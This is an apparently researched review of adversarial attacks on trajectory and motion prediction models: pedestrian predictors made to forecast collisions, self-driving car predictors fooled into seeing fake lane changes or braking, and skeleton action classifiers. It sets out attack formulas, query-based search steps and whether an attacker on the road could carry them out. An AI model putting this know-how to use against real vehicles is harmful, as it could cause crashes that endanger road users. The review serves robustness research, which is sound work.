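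This doesn't show that the last two designs are more robust, because the scenes also differ. An attacker needs a neighbour within reach, and TrajNet++ is weighted towards scenes that have one. The other recordings are often sparse. *Joint Metrics Matter* (Weng, Hoshino and colleagues, 2023) reports averages of 1.4 to 5.9 pedestrians per sequence in four of the five ETH and UCY scenes, and 1.5 in the version of the Stanford data it used. A fair ranking would require testing all six models with the same attack on the same scenes.

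The comparison of losses is better controlled, because every row is for D-Pool.

| Perturbation | Collision rate | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 17.6% | 19.9 cm |
| All distances equal | 44.7% | 17.9 cm |
| Nearest neighbour and moment | 84.8% | 4.1 cm |
| Learned weights | 88.0% | 4.2 cm |

Most of the improvement comes from having a definite target. Averaging used almost all the allowed change and still failed in more than half the scenes, whereas targeting the nearest point nearly doubled the success rate with less than a quarter of the change. The learned weights added only 3.2 percentage points, so easier targets like Ben seem to decide the outcome in relatively few scenes. But the weights can still reduce the change needed in a particular scene. In one illustrated scene, averaging failed with an average change of 15.5 centimetres, the nearest-point attack succeeded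 with 4, and the attack with learned weights succeeded with 1.4.

S-ATTack alters the path of only one of the two people in the predicted collision. Saadatnejad and colleagues also give a single example in which altering a third person's path makes the model predict a collision between two others, but they left this kind of attack for later work.

### Perturbations made for another model

The team then tested the perturbations made for each of the four TrajNet++ models on the other three, and on Social Forces, the older model with a hand-written repulsion rule. Each row below is labelled with the model the perturbations were made for, and each column with the model under attack. The numbers are collision rates in per cent.

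| Perturbations | Used on Social-LSTM | Used on Social Attention | Used on Social-GAN | Used on D-Pool | Used on Social Forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for Social-LSTM | 89.8 | 53.0 | 40.8 | 88.4 | 0.69 |
| Made for Social Attention | 82.7 | 86.4 | 59.7 | 81.3 | 0.70 |
| Made for Social-GAN | 85.1 | 57.8 | 85.0 | 55.6 | 1.30 |
| Made for D-Pool | 68.3 | 70.0 | 84.1 | 88.0 | 0.60 |

When a perturbation made for one learned model was used on another, it produced a collision in about 69% of scenes on average. The lowest rate, 40.8%, is about three times Social-GAN's rate without an attack. Transfer also depends heavily on direction. Perturbations made for Social-GAN work very well on Social-LSTM, but those made for Social-LSTM work less than half as well on Social-GAN.

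The white-box results may understate the problem. Perturbations made for Social-LSTM caused slightly more collisions on D-Pool (88.4%) than those made for D-Pool itself (88.0%). The difference is tiny, but an attack with full access to D-Pool should have done at least as well as one made for another model. Unless the Social-LSTM perturbations were larger, the D-Pool attack must have missed some collisions that were possible within the budget.

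The table does not include the size of the changes, so some of the successful transfers may rely on larger changes than the main results suggest. The illustrated example of transfer has an average change of 15.1 centimetres, well above the 4.2-centimetre average for D-Pool.

The four models also have a lot in common, including their training data. The team sees the transfer as evidence of shared defects, or of biases in the data that lead different models to rely on the same fragile cues. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* similarly notes that attacks on vehicle models transfer remarkably well between models trained on similar datasets. It is still unclear how well S-ATTack would transfer to a model trained on quite different crowds.

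Social Forces had a predicted collision rate of zero before the attack and about 1% afterwards. Its repulsion rule pushes two predicted paths apart whenever they get close, regardless of how the walkers got there. But Saadatnejad and colleagues never designed an attack for Social Forces, and perturbations made for neural networks may be the wrong ones for it. Keeping predicted paths apart also doesn't ensure that people will follow them, and the team acknowledges that Social Forces is less accurate than the learned models.

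### What counts as a collision?

The usual error measures, ADE and FDE, can miss failures like these. Many recent models produce 20 possible futures for a scene, and researchers usually score the prediction for each person using whichever future comes closest to that person's real path. The predictions for two friends walking side by side could both score well even if no single future has both friends in the right place. When Weng and colleagues used the same future to score everyone in a scene, the errors roughly doubled. In one of their examples, a model has an excellent ADE although it predicts that two people will collide.

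The collision rate detects some of these failures because it depends on people's predicted positions relative to each other. It is also better suited to studying attacks, because researchers can identify a collision from the forecast alone. To measure the ADE after an attack, they have to compare the new forecast with what the walker really did, even though the walker never took the altered path that the model received as input.

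The standard is also strict. Two people whose centres are 0.2 metres apart would overlap, since an adult's shoulders are roughly twice that width. When Weng and colleagues applied this distance to the real paths in ETH and UCY, only about 0.5% of pedestrians came that close to anyone, and 2.1% in the densest scene. They found far higher rates in the forecasts of unattacked models, at 5% to 11% by one of their two counting methods and 15% to 37% by the other.

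Rates from different papers do not compare well, though:

- *Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* uses 0.4 metres instead of 0.2.
- Weng and colleagues check the whole line between one predicted position and the next. S-ATTack's matrix has distances only at the time steps, which are 0.4 seconds apart, so two people walking towards each other can pass straight through one another without producing a small entry.
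- Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, compare the predicted path with the neighbours' real paths, not their predicted ones. They report 9.4% for D-Pool without an attack, where the S-ATTack experiments have 7.3%.

The measure can also count people walking together as colliding. *Predicting pedestrian trajectories at different densities* (2023) animated real paths that it had flagged as collisions and found that some belonged to people walking in groups. In its dense crowds, a radius of 0.2 metres gave nearly twice as many predicted collisions as a smaller one. People walking in groups could explain part of the 7.3% in S-ATTack's main result, but not the jump from 7.3% to 88.0% in the same scenes.

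A predicted collision may also come from how a model makes its forecasts. According to *Social NCE* (2020), Social-STGCNN forecasts without the latest states of nearby people, which causes a "notoriously high collision rate" further into the future. Such a model might handle the recorded part of the scene well and still predict that two people will collide, because it doesn't update one path as the other develops. This may partly explain Social-STGCNN's 16.3% before the attack.

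The consequences of a falsely predicted collision depend on what uses the forecast. A delivery robot might slow down unnecessarily if the model predicts that two people ahead will bump into each other. It is more dangerous for the model to predict a clear path that someone then steps into. S-ATTack does not test for this mistake, but *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) does for cars. In its "false negative collision attack", a vehicle drives into the self-driving car after the model has predicted that it will miss.

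The results support the fairly narrow conclusion that small changes to one walker's record can make these models predict something real walkers almost never do. The models may still have learned something about how people avoid each other, which the team tested in separate experiments.

### How much is 20 centimetres?

Saadatnejad and colleagues justify their limit on the size of the shifts by comparing it with measurement error. This is a good argument that nobody would notice shifts of that size, but it doesn't mean that ordinary errors have the same effect, because the attack also chooses the pattern of the shifts. Random noise affected D-Pool far less than the attack did, but real errors are probably not purely random. A camera system that places someone too far to the left may do so for several frames in a row, which moves the path sideways but hardly changes its shape.

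Changes in shape can have much larger effects. Someone walking at 1.3 metres per second covers 52 centimetres between two recorded positions. If the last position moves 4 centimetres to the side, the final step points about 4 degrees off course. A model that extended that step in a straight line would put the person 52 centimetres to the side after twelve more steps, enough to reach someone walking alongside. The six models are all more complex than this, but the example shows how an error of a few centimetres can grow over a 4.8-second forecast.

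The attack doesn't require the altered path to be smooth, so some of its changes may not look like walking. Smoothing the path before forecasting and retraining the model on attacked examples each reduced the collision rate, but neither removed the problem.

Ordinary detection and tracking errors can still change a forecast substantially. Bahari and colleagues ran a standard detection and tracking system on a recording from nuScenes, a collection of driving data, and gave its output to EqMotion, a newer pedestrian model. The resulting forecast was far from the one EqMotion made from the correct positions. In the same scene, a PGD attack moved the forecast by more than 2 metres. This single example shows that such large errors can happen, but not how often.

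### Newer pedestrian models

Nobody appears to have published S-ATTack results for models from 2025 or 2026. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test in *TrajRS*, using PGD on four models from 2020 to 2022: Trajectron++, AgentFormer, MemoNet and the diffusion model MID. They altered the records of both the person whose path the model was predicting and that person's neighbours.

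The test used by Zhang's team is hard for an attacker to pass. Each model predicts 20 possible futures, and on the ETH and UCY data the attack counts as successful only if even the most accurate one has an ADE above 2 metres. Without an attack, the most accurate future has an ADE of 0.21 to 0.29 metres, so the error has to grow about sevenfold or more. The team plotted the attack results as curves alongside those for its defence. It did not count collisions, so the experiment doesn't show whether S-ATTack's kind of failure is as easy to cause in these models.

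Current models predict few collisions on clean data. *Revisiting Numerical Forecasting Models for Language-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2026) lists rates of 2.2% to 3.0% for five models on ETH and UCY, including LMTraj-SUP, which treats forecasting as a language task. These rates are weak evidence of how the models would perform under attack. Of the six models tested with S-ATTack, D-Pool had the lowest collision rate before the attack, and its rate rose to 88.0% under it.

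## How can a driver's apparent intention be changed?

When a car in the next lane edges towards the line, the driver behind expects a lane change and slows down. A self-driving car uses a trajectory prediction model to anticipate the same manoeuvre. The predicted path curves for a lane change and is shorter for braking. An attacker can therefore choose which manoeuvre to make the model predict, as Koren's team chose between punches and handshakes. Between 2022 and 2026, researchers developed this idea further for cars than anyone has for pedestrians or skeletons.

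### Error in a chosen direction

If an attacker wants a car to look as if it is about to move left, a forecast that errs to the right is useless, yet ADE and FDE treat the two alike. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, dealt with this by measuring the error in one direction at a time:

D = (1/T) Σ_t (p_t − s_t) · r_t

Here p_t is the car's predicted position at future step *t*, s_t is its true position, and r_t is an arrow of length 1 that points left, right, forwards or backwards relative to the car's direction of travel. The dot product with this arrow keeps only the part of the error that lies in the chosen direction.

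Suppose a car drives straight for three seconds while the forecast drifts to the left, with the gap growing by 0.6 metres every half second to reach 3.6 metres at the end. The leftward error is the average gap over the six half-second steps, 2.1 metres. The rightward error is −2.1 metres and the forward error is zero. If the forecast were instead 2.1 metres too far left at three of the steps and 2.1 metres too far right at the other three, the ADE would still be 2.1 metres, but the leftward error would be zero.

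Zhang and colleagues assumed that an average error of 1.85 metres, half a lane width in their data, is likely to affect how a self-driving car behaves. When the average error is that large, the last predicted position is usually in another lane. In the example, the forecast ends almost a full lane to the left.

### A lane change that never happens

The attacker in this work drives a car near the self-driving one, along a path chosen to mislead it. The team simulated this by altering one car's recorded positions. No position could move by more than 1 metre, so a car in the middle of its lane would stay in that lane. Speed, acceleration and the rate at which acceleration changes had to stay within three standard deviations of the dataset's average. Whenever a PGD step broke one of these limits, the team shrank the whole perturbation until it complied.

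The attack was tested on three models (GRIP++, Trajectron++ and FQA), using 100 scenes from each of three collections of recordings. Apolloscape and nuScenes cover city traffic, and NGSIM covers highways. The attack raised the average error by 167% and the final error by 150%. Attacks aimed in one direction moved the forecast by an average of 2.03 metres sideways or 3.84 metres lengthways, and 62.2% of attacks moved it by more than 1.85 metres, which is half a lane width. That share appears to include the lengthways attacks, for which half a lane width has no special meaning.

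These figures are for a single forecast. A self-driving car makes a new forecast several times a second, so it may replace a bad one before reacting much to it. When the team tried to mislead every forecast over three seconds of Apolloscape traffic, the sideways error fell to 0.95 metres, from 2.49 for single forecasts, and the lengthways error fell to 1.55 metres, from 6.31. Only 22% of these attacks caused an error above 1.85 metres, compared with 53.6% for single forecasts. The longer attack is harder because each recorded position feeds into several forecasts, and a shift that misleads one may make it harder to mislead the next.

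A weaker attack can still make the self-driving car brake hard. In one scene, a car drives alongside the self-driving car and stays in its lane. With shifts of at most 0.5 metres, the leftward error rose from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, and the predicted path crossed the self-driving car's own. Under the planning rules of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, the self-driving car would try to stop before the crossing point. This would require a deceleration of 12 metres per second squared. Most road cars cannot brake that hard, so the car would brake as hard as it could and risk being hit from behind. The error was well below the 1.85-metre threshold, which suggests that the threshold is only a rough guide.

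The same method can hide a manoeuvre. In another scene, a car was moving into the self-driving car's lane, but the altered path made the model predict that the car would go straight on. The team calculated that the self-driving car would have recognised the lane change 2.5 seconds later than it should have. Retraining and smoothing did not prevent this. In a third example, the attack made a car about 10 metres ahead seem to brake by raising the backward error from 0.22 to 2.99 metres.

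The team also tested a fake lane change on the complete Apollo 6.0 software in a driving simulator, and the simulated car braked. This test is useful because Apollo has its own prediction model and the attack had to work through the rest of the software too. But it was only one staged scene, so it can't show how often the attack would succeed.

### Changing the controls instead of the positions

An attack that moves recorded positions one by one can produce a path that no car could drive. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, avoided this by perturbing the car's controls, meaning its acceleration *a* and the curvature κ of its path, which depends on the steering. They then computed the positions from the controls with a bicycle model, a standard simplification that treats a car as if it had one front and one rear wheel:

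v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t · Δt

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + v_t · κ_t · Δt

Here *v* is the speed, θ is the heading and Δt is the time between steps. At each step, the car moves v_t · Δt in the direction θ_t. If a car at 10 metres per second adds a curvature of 0.01 per metre for half a second, its heading turns by 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. It then drifts sideways by 25 centimetres every half second until it steers back. A change to the controls therefore changes all later positions, whereas an attack on positions can move one without changing the next.

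The positions in nuScenes are half a second apart, which is too coarse to calculate the controls accurately, so Cao's team first fitted a finer path through them. PGD then changed the controls over 30 rounds, with a loss that rewarded forecast error and penalised coming close to other cars, straying more than about a metre from the original path, or exceeding what a real car can do. The attacker in this experiment knows the model's weights and everyone's past and future movements.

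The team tested two models, AgentFormer and Trajectron++, each with and without a map of the road, on all 150 validation scenes in nuScenes. They sum up the rise in error as more than 50%. The ADE rose by 70% to 85% across the four cases, for example from 1.83 to 3.39 metres for AgentFormer with a map. The final error rose by 25% to 109%.

Cao's team also ran the earlier attack by Zhang and colleagues on the same scenes. It raised AgentFormer's error only to 2.34 metres, and 10% of its paths bent more sharply than a car can turn. When the team replaced the attack's limits with realistic ones, the error was 1.88 metres, almost the same as without an attack. This suggests that much of the earlier attack's strength came from paths that no car could follow. The comparison isn't completely fair, though, because the older attack ran for 30 rounds here and up to 100 in its original form.

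Another version of AdvDO required the car to end the observed stretch exactly as it did in the recording. AgentFormer's error then rose to only 2.23 metres, an increase about a quarter as large as under the full attack. Most of the effect therefore depends on the car being somewhere else, or moving differently, at the moment of the forecast. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* points out that a car that has driven the altered path might not go on to follow the recorded future. This makes it harder to tell how much of the error is the model's mistake.

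### Effects on everyone else's forecast

AdvDO can also change a model's predictions for drivers whose own movements the attacker has not altered. In the paper's illustration, altering one car's history changes the forecast for another car from a right turn to a left turn. The attack works through the part of the model that represents how road users influence each other, as S-ATTack does when it shifts the predicted paths of a pedestrian's neighbours.

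On average, the attack raises the error in forecasts for other road users much less than the error in the attacker's own forecast. Under attack, the average displacement error (ADE) for the other road users was 2.03 metres with AgentFormer and 1.98 metres with Trajectron++. The team does not give the same figures without an attack. If the overall errors of the unattacked models with maps (1.83 and 1.88 metres) are a fair comparison, the errors rose by about 11% and 5%.

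Zhang and colleagues deleted half or all of the surrounding traffic from the Apolloscape scenes, and the prediction error under attack stayed about the same. At least in these models, the forecast for a car seems to depend mostly on that car's own recent path. An attacker who wants to change a driver's apparent intention would therefore do best to control that driver's car.

### From a wrong forecast to a crash

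To find out whether wrong forecasts lead to accidents, Cao and colleagues connected the attacked model to two simulated planners, which choose a self-driving car's path. The rule-based planner always follows the middle of a lane. The other uses model predictive control (MPC), which compares many possible paths and can swerve. The team tested each planner in open-loop runs, where the car made one six-second plan and followed it to the end, and in closed-loop runs, where it made a new plan every half second. In the closed-loop runs, the attack had to distort six forecasts in a row.

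| Planner | Replanning | Collisions | Drove off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | None | 26 of 150 | Not possible by design |
| Rule-based | Every 0.5 s | 12 of 150 | Not possible by design |
| MPC | None | 10 of 150 | 43 of 150 |
| MPC | Every 0.5 s | 7 of 150 | 23 of 150 |

Replanning roughly halved the rule-based planner's collisions. It also roughly halved the number of times the MPC planner left the road, but cut that planner's collisions only from 10 to 7. Real self-driving cars also replan as they drive, so the closed-loop rows, with collisions in 5% to 8% of scenes, are more relevant. The MPC planner hit fewer cars because it could dodge them, but it often left the road.

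These numbers are hard to interpret for two reasons. The team does not report how often the same planners crashed without an attack, so some of the accidents may have happened anyway. The other cars also replayed recorded movements and could not react. In one example, the attack makes the self-driving car stop and another car hits it from behind, but a real driver might have braked in time.

Tests on real roads have not filled this gap. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran prediction models live in an Audi Q8 at three junctions and perturbed their inputs with PGD, which pushed the final error up to about 8 metres. The forecasts did not control the car, and they predicted the Audi's own path, so the test does not show whether a self-driving car would misread another driver.

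### Aiming for a particular path

An attacker who maximises the leftward error has little control over the rest of the forecast. It might show a gentle lane change or a car shooting across the road. Tan, Wang and Kantaros (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors*, let the attacker specify the whole path. Their method, TA4TP, minimises

J = Σ_t w_t · ‖p̃_t − y_t‖₂

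where p̃_t is the position the model predicts under attack, y_t is the position the attacker wants it to predict, and the weights w_t add up to 1. The team made the weights grow towards the end of the forecast, because where a car seems to be heading often matters more than how it gets there. This is close to the spatial term in Koren's attack, without the tolerance around each target. The limits on the altered path are the ones that Zhang and colleagues used.

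The attacker again has full access to the model. On GRIP++ and Trajectron++, the target paths were on average 0.9 to 2.7 metres from the true ones, and the attacked forecasts were 0.03 to 0.28 metres from their targets. Adding slight random noise to the original paths instead left the forecasts 1.0 to 2.3 metres from the targets. In one example, however, the target car moved much faster than the recorded one, and the attack could produce that forecast only with looser limits on the altered path.

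The results without an attack look too good, which casts some doubt on the rest. GRIP++ had an average error of 1.3 centimetres on Apolloscape, while *DTP-Attack* reports 1.66 metres for the same model and data. Random shifts of up to 2% of the distance between neighbouring positions raised the 1.3-centimetre error to 41 centimetres. The models may have seen the test scenes during training and more or less memorised them, which might make them unusually easy to steer. Tan and colleagues do not discuss the difference.

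Computation time is another obstacle. With the faster of two optimisers, calculating one altered path took 13 to 162 seconds on average, although the path covers only two or three seconds of driving. Cutting the search from 100 rounds to 10 reduced the average to between 4 and 39 seconds, and the resulting forecasts were 0.08 to 0.36 metres from their targets. The team suggests that an attacker could prepare a library of paths in advance and pick a suitable one on the road, but did not test this.

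### Finding a path with yes-or-no answers

PGD needs the model's gradient, which an outsider normally cannot get. *DTP-Attack*, from March 2026, instead checks only whether each trial path works. A fake left turn works if the leftward error, measured with Zhang's formula, is more than 2 metres. The threshold is the same for fake right turns and 3 metres for fake acceleration or braking.

All possible versions of the recorded path then fall into two regions, one where the attack works and one where it does not. The real path lies in the region where it does not. The attacker looks for the closest point to it on the other side of the boundary, and the search goes like this:

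1. Try random versions of the path until one gets a yes. This version may be wildly different from the real path.
2. Move it towards the real path, to somewhere near the boundary.
3. Take a random step at right angles to the line that leads to the real path. If the answer becomes no, go back, make the step 5% shorter and try again.
4. Take a small step straight towards the real path. If the answer becomes no, go back, make this step 10% shorter and try again.
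5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the forward steps become negligible or 1,000 rounds have passed.

The sideways step changes the trial path while barely increasing its distance from the real one. If the two paths are 2 metres apart, a sideways step of 0.3 metres increases the distance only to √(2² + 0.3²), or about 2.02 metres. A forward step of 0.1 metres then reduces it to about 1.92 metres. The search may be able to step forward from the new position even if the boundary blocked it at the old one, so over many rounds it moves along the boundary towards the point closest to the real path.

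(The published algorithm also stops when the latest distance minus the previous one is below a tiny threshold. Taken literally, that would end the search after the first improvement, because the difference is then negative. The designers presumably meant the size of the difference.)

This method suits trajectories because they contain few values to adjust. A car's history in nuScenes has four positions, so the attacker searches over eight numbers. In one example, the difference from the real path fell from 9.48 to 1.20 after 24 queries, then to 0.29 after 2,007. That exceeds the stated budget of 1,000 queries per scene, but each round needs at least two queries, so the limit seems to apply to rounds.

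### What the yes-or-no attack achieved

The tests used 100 scenes from each dataset. An attack on the apparent manoeuvre counted as a success if it passed the threshold and the altered path fit a model of how cars move. A separate set of attacks was designed to make the whole forecast less accurate.

| Model | Recordings | Manoeuvre changed | ADE before | ADE after accuracy attack | Size of change in accuracy attack |
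|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | nuScenes | 81% | 4.34 m | 8.27 m | 0.21 |
| GRIP++ | Apolloscape | 76% | 1.66 m | 4.68 m | 0.29 |
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 78% | 3.84 m | 8.15 m | 0.12 |
| Trajectron++ | Apolloscape | 80% | 1.00 m | 4.23 m | 0.36 |
| Trajectron++ with map | nuScenes | 41% | 1.99 m | 4.05 m | 0.45 |

The attack changed the apparent manoeuvre in 41% to 81% of cases, and the accuracy attacks multiplied the average displacement error (ADE) by 1.9 to 4.2. A map seems to make the model much more resistant to the attack, because the attacker cannot alter the road layout. The attack succeeded about half as often on a model with a map as on the same model without one.

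The designers say that the manoeuvre attacks needed changes of less than 0.45 metres, but the sizes they report are for the accuracy attacks. They describe these sizes as mean squared errors in metres, although a squared distance should be in square metres. If 0.45 is a squared value, the typical shift is its square root, about 0.67 metres. Single positions could also have shifted by more than the average.

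The multiples of 1.9 to 4.2 depend heavily on the threshold the designers chose, because the search stops close to it. For the ADE, the threshold was 7.5 metres on nuScenes and 3.5 metres on Apolloscape. Trajectron++ shows the largest increase on Apolloscape partly because its error there was so low before the attack. With the map, the average error after the attack was only 4.05 metres, so many of those attacks must have fallen well short of the 7.5-metre threshold.

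The manoeuvre results are similarly puzzling. With the map, the average leftward error under attack was 2.01 metres, just over the threshold, even though 59% of manoeuvre attacks on this model failed. Either the average excludes the failed attacks, or most of the failed attacks passed the threshold with a path that a car could not drive. The second explanation would undermine the designers' argument that a path stays realistic as long as it stays close to the original.

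### Could a driver get the answers?

The designers present the attack as practical on real roads because it needs no access to the inside of the model. The search needs only a yes or no for each trial path, but the attacker needs the model's full numerical forecast to get that answer. The success test calculates the error in metres between the forecast and the car's true future path, then compares it with the threshold. The search discards most of the information in the forecast. Zhang and colleagues had already built an attack for someone with access to full forecasts. It moves a swarm of ten candidate paths towards the best ones found so far, and on Apolloscape it did about as well as their white-box attack.

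An attacker driving on the road can't see the target model's forecast or know the future. Not knowing the future is the smaller problem, because attackers know where they plan to drive and only have to predict how the surrounding traffic will move during the attack. Zhang's team tested this on 75 scenes. Their attacker used GRIP++ to predict the other road users' next three seconds and planned the altered path around that prediction. The attack kept 95% of its effect, although the attacker still had full access to the target model.

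The forecast is much harder to get. A driver could watch whether the self-driving car brakes, but that also depends on the planner, and the car may brake for other reasons. The driver would also have to recreate the same traffic situation for every query. *DTP-Attack*'s search makes most of its progress in about the first 300 queries. Someone with a test track and the right car might manage 300 repeats, but not in ordinary traffic.

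A more realistic attacker would prepare the path on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the car's model. Zhang's team measured transfer as the error on the new model relative to the error on the model the path was made for. The scores were 61% to 65% when FQA was the new model, about 40% for GRIP++ and about 16% for Trajectron++. Cao and colleagues found transfer rates of at least 77% between versions of the same model with and without a map, and some transfer between different models. An attacker who knows roughly which model a car uses would therefore have a much better chance of success.

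Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, built an attack for someone who cannot see the target's prediction model. At each step, the attacker observes the traffic, uses a substitute model to predict how it will develop, plans the rest of the perturbation and carries out the next part. In simulation, the attack caused unnecessary braking in 9 of 12 scenes and raised the risk of a collision in 4 of another 10.

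Their attacker, however, misleads the other car by falsifying sensor data that the cars share, not by how it drives. The false data makes a third car appear up to half a metre from its real position. The team thinks the attack transfers well mainly because it disrupts the tracking of cars over time, which happens before any forecast. The result may therefore be weak evidence about whether an unusual way of driving would transfer. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) also attacked the sensors, because they thought that directly changing the attacker's own path would be of limited use in the real world.

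## When is an altered movement still the same movement?

An attack exposes a mistake only if the right answer has stayed the same. This is easy to check for a photograph. If people still see a cat in the altered picture, a model that outputs "dog" is wrong. Movements are harder to check because the altered recording may show something no body or car could do, which leaves no right answer to compare with. It may also show a different movement, in which case the model should change its prediction.

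### Holding the skeleton together

A perturbation budget alone does not keep bones the same length, because neighbouring joints can shift in opposite directions. In *Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, Liu, Akhtar and Mian (2019) designed an attack called CIASA to prevent these changes in bone length. It targets classifiers that name the action in a skeleton sequence.

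CIASA takes small steps towards a chosen wrong label. After each step, it clips every joint's shift to the budget and then repairs the bones. The repair works outwards from the root of the skeleton. It slides each joint along the line of its bone until the bone has its original length, then moves the rest of the limb by the same amount. (These corrections add up along a limb and come after the clipping, so a hand or foot may end up beyond the budget.)

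To keep the movement smooth, the loss includes each joint's acceleration, computed from three successive positions:

x_{t+1} + x_{t−1} − 2x_t

A hand that advances steadily from 0 to 2 to 4 centimetres has an acceleration of 4 + 0 − 2 × 2 = 0. Moving only the middle position, to 3, changes the acceleration to −2. Moving all three positions by the same amount leaves the acceleration at 0, so the term discourages jitter but permits a slow drift. Koren's temporal term, by contrast, penalises even steady movement.

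To keep altered poses possible, Liu and colleagues trained a small network to tell them from real ones by the angles between pairs of major bones. The attack gets a lower loss when the network classifies its poses as real. The network can catch odd combinations of angles that separate limits on how far each joint bends would miss, but a pose that passes may still be impossible.

CIASA tried to make the classifier choose the label it had rated least likely. With a perturbation limit of 0.012, or about 3% of the skeleton's height by the team's conversion, it succeeded more than 99% of the time on both datasets. With a third of that limit, it still succeeded 78% to 89% of the time.

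The team showed the effect of the constraints only in example figures. Without spatial constraints, an attack on the legs changed bone lengths at random. The repair step fixed the lengths but left unnatural poses, and the second network made the poses realistic. In that example, all three versions still changed the model's prediction from "drink water" to "jump up". The team gave no separate success rates for the three versions and did not ask viewers to compare the movements.

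SMART, an attack that Wang, He and colleagues released in 2019 and published in 2021, also targets action classifiers. Its constraints compare the altered movement with the original, which suits fast actions better than CIASA's term does. A punch naturally has high acceleration, and CIASA's term penalises that acceleration along with the jitter.

### What the constraints cost

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-constrained Attack against Convolution-based Human Motion Prediction*, took up SMART's approach and measured its price. Their targets forecast a person's next poses from that person's previous ones. This is closer to reaction prediction than naming an action is, because the output is again a movement. The attack maximises

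L = L_pred − λ · (L_temp + L_BL), with λ = 0.5

L_pred is the average error of the forecast. L_temp measures how much the attack has changed each joint's velocity and acceleration, and L_BL how much it has changed the bone lengths. The smallest budget was 1% of the shortest side of a box around the movement, or about 3 millimetres in Human3.6M, a large collection of motion recordings. (The paper gives the unit as metres, but the average side is 329.5, which can only be millimetres.)

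The table shows the average error per joint, in millimetres, for forecasts one second ahead.

| Model | No attack | No constraints | Velocity and acceleration only | Bone length only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTD | 114.3 | 267.7 | 224.4 | 232.5 | 210.5 |
| TrajectoryCNN | 110.6 | 284.6 | 249.6 | 259.9 | 233.8 |
| HRI | 112.1 | 248.7 | 217.6 | 220.6 | 209.4 |

With both constraints, the attack added 29% to 37% less error, while the average change in acceleration fell by 76% to 90% and the change in bone length by 63% to 88%. The attack is still strong, so most of its effect does not depend on stretched bones or sudden jerks. The bones still change length slightly because the constraints are penalties, not fixed limits.

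Altering the last frames increases prediction error the most. HRI takes 50 frames as input. Altering the first 16 raised its one-second error only from 112.1 to 112.9 millimetres, while altering the last two raised it to 191.6.

### Can people see the difference?

Judging their own examples, Duan and colleagues found the altered poses hard to distinguish from the originals in still frames, but in an animation the person seemed to shake. Simple arithmetic suggests why animation makes the alterations easier to see. If an attack shifts a joint 3 millimetres forwards and 3 millimetres back in alternate frames, no single pose looks wrong. But the attack alters the joint's velocity by 6 millimetres per frame and its acceleration by 12 millimetres per frame squared. The effect doubles again with each further derivative, reaching 24 for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

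The most recent attempt to remove the shaking is from June 2026. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, argue that staying close to the original does not make a movement natural, because natural movements are sparse and most of their near neighbours look wrong. They therefore used a diffusion model trained on real movements to guide the changes:

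1. Pick a wrong label at random.
2. Add random noise to the original movement and to the current altered version.
3. Have the diffusion model remove a little of the noise from each, giving it the true label for the original and the wrong label for the altered version.
4. Use the difference between the two results to update the altered version.
5. Stop if the classifier now gives a wrong label. Otherwise, repeat from step 2 with a different amount of noise.

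The team compared this with SMART and with I-FGSM, a plain gradient attack without body constraints. The results below are averages over four recent classifiers on 100STYLE, a clean motion-capture collection of 100 styles of locomotion. All four classifiers used randomized smoothing, a defence that combines a model's predictions on many noisy copies of the input. Roughness is based on the fourth derivative of joint position. Lower values are better in the last three columns.

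| Attack | Success rate | Roughness | Bone-length variation | Foot skating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 79.2% | 169.3 | 15.1 | 0.168 |
| SMART | 34.2% | 111.3 | 4.0 | 0.159 |
| Chang and colleagues | 100% | 16.4 | 3.1 | 0.079 |

SMART's success rate was 45 percentage points below that of the unconstrained attack here, and 17 and 28 points below it on two other datasets. These gaps come partly from SMART's constraints and partly from the defence, which interfered with its gradients. Adapting SMART to the defence raised its success rate against one classifier from 43% to 81%, but made the movements much worse, with bone-length variation rising from 4.0 to 32.6.

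On NTU60, which was recorded with a Kinect camera, the new attack had almost no advantage in quality. Its roughness was 396, compared with 399 for I-FGSM and 404 for SMART, and SMART kept bone lengths steadier. Noise in the recordings probably hides most of the difference. The same may be true of the SBU recordings that Koren's team used, since they also come from a Kinect.

Chang and colleagues also showed volunteers batches of movements with the same original label, some altered and some not, and asked them to pick the ones they thought had been altered. The volunteers picked movements altered by the new attack least often. This is good evidence that those movements look natural, but the researchers didn't ask the volunteers which action or style they saw.

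This omission matters because the attack steers a movement towards what the diffusion model has learned about a different label. In another test, the attack ran to the end without using the classifier, and 97.5% of the altered movements still received a wrong label. The study can't distinguish between two explanations for this result. The diffusion model and the classifiers may share weaknesses because they were trained on the same recordings, or the attack may really have turned one style of walking into another, in which case the classifiers were right.

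### Turning a body without changing it

Some alterations certainly leave a movement intact. Rotating a whole recording by 90 degrees changes no bone length, joint angle or speed, and the correct forecast is the original one rotated by the same amount. *Fooling Neural Networks for Motion Forecasting via Adversarial Attacks* (Medina and Loh, 2024) tested six motion predictors by rotating the input about the vertical axis and, separately, by moving it sideways or rescaling it.

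Most of the models were sensitive to plain rotations and translations. STS-GCN, a graph network, was the most sensitive. Translation hardly affected MotionMixer, as one would expect, because its input is how far each joint has moved since the previous frame, not where the joint is.

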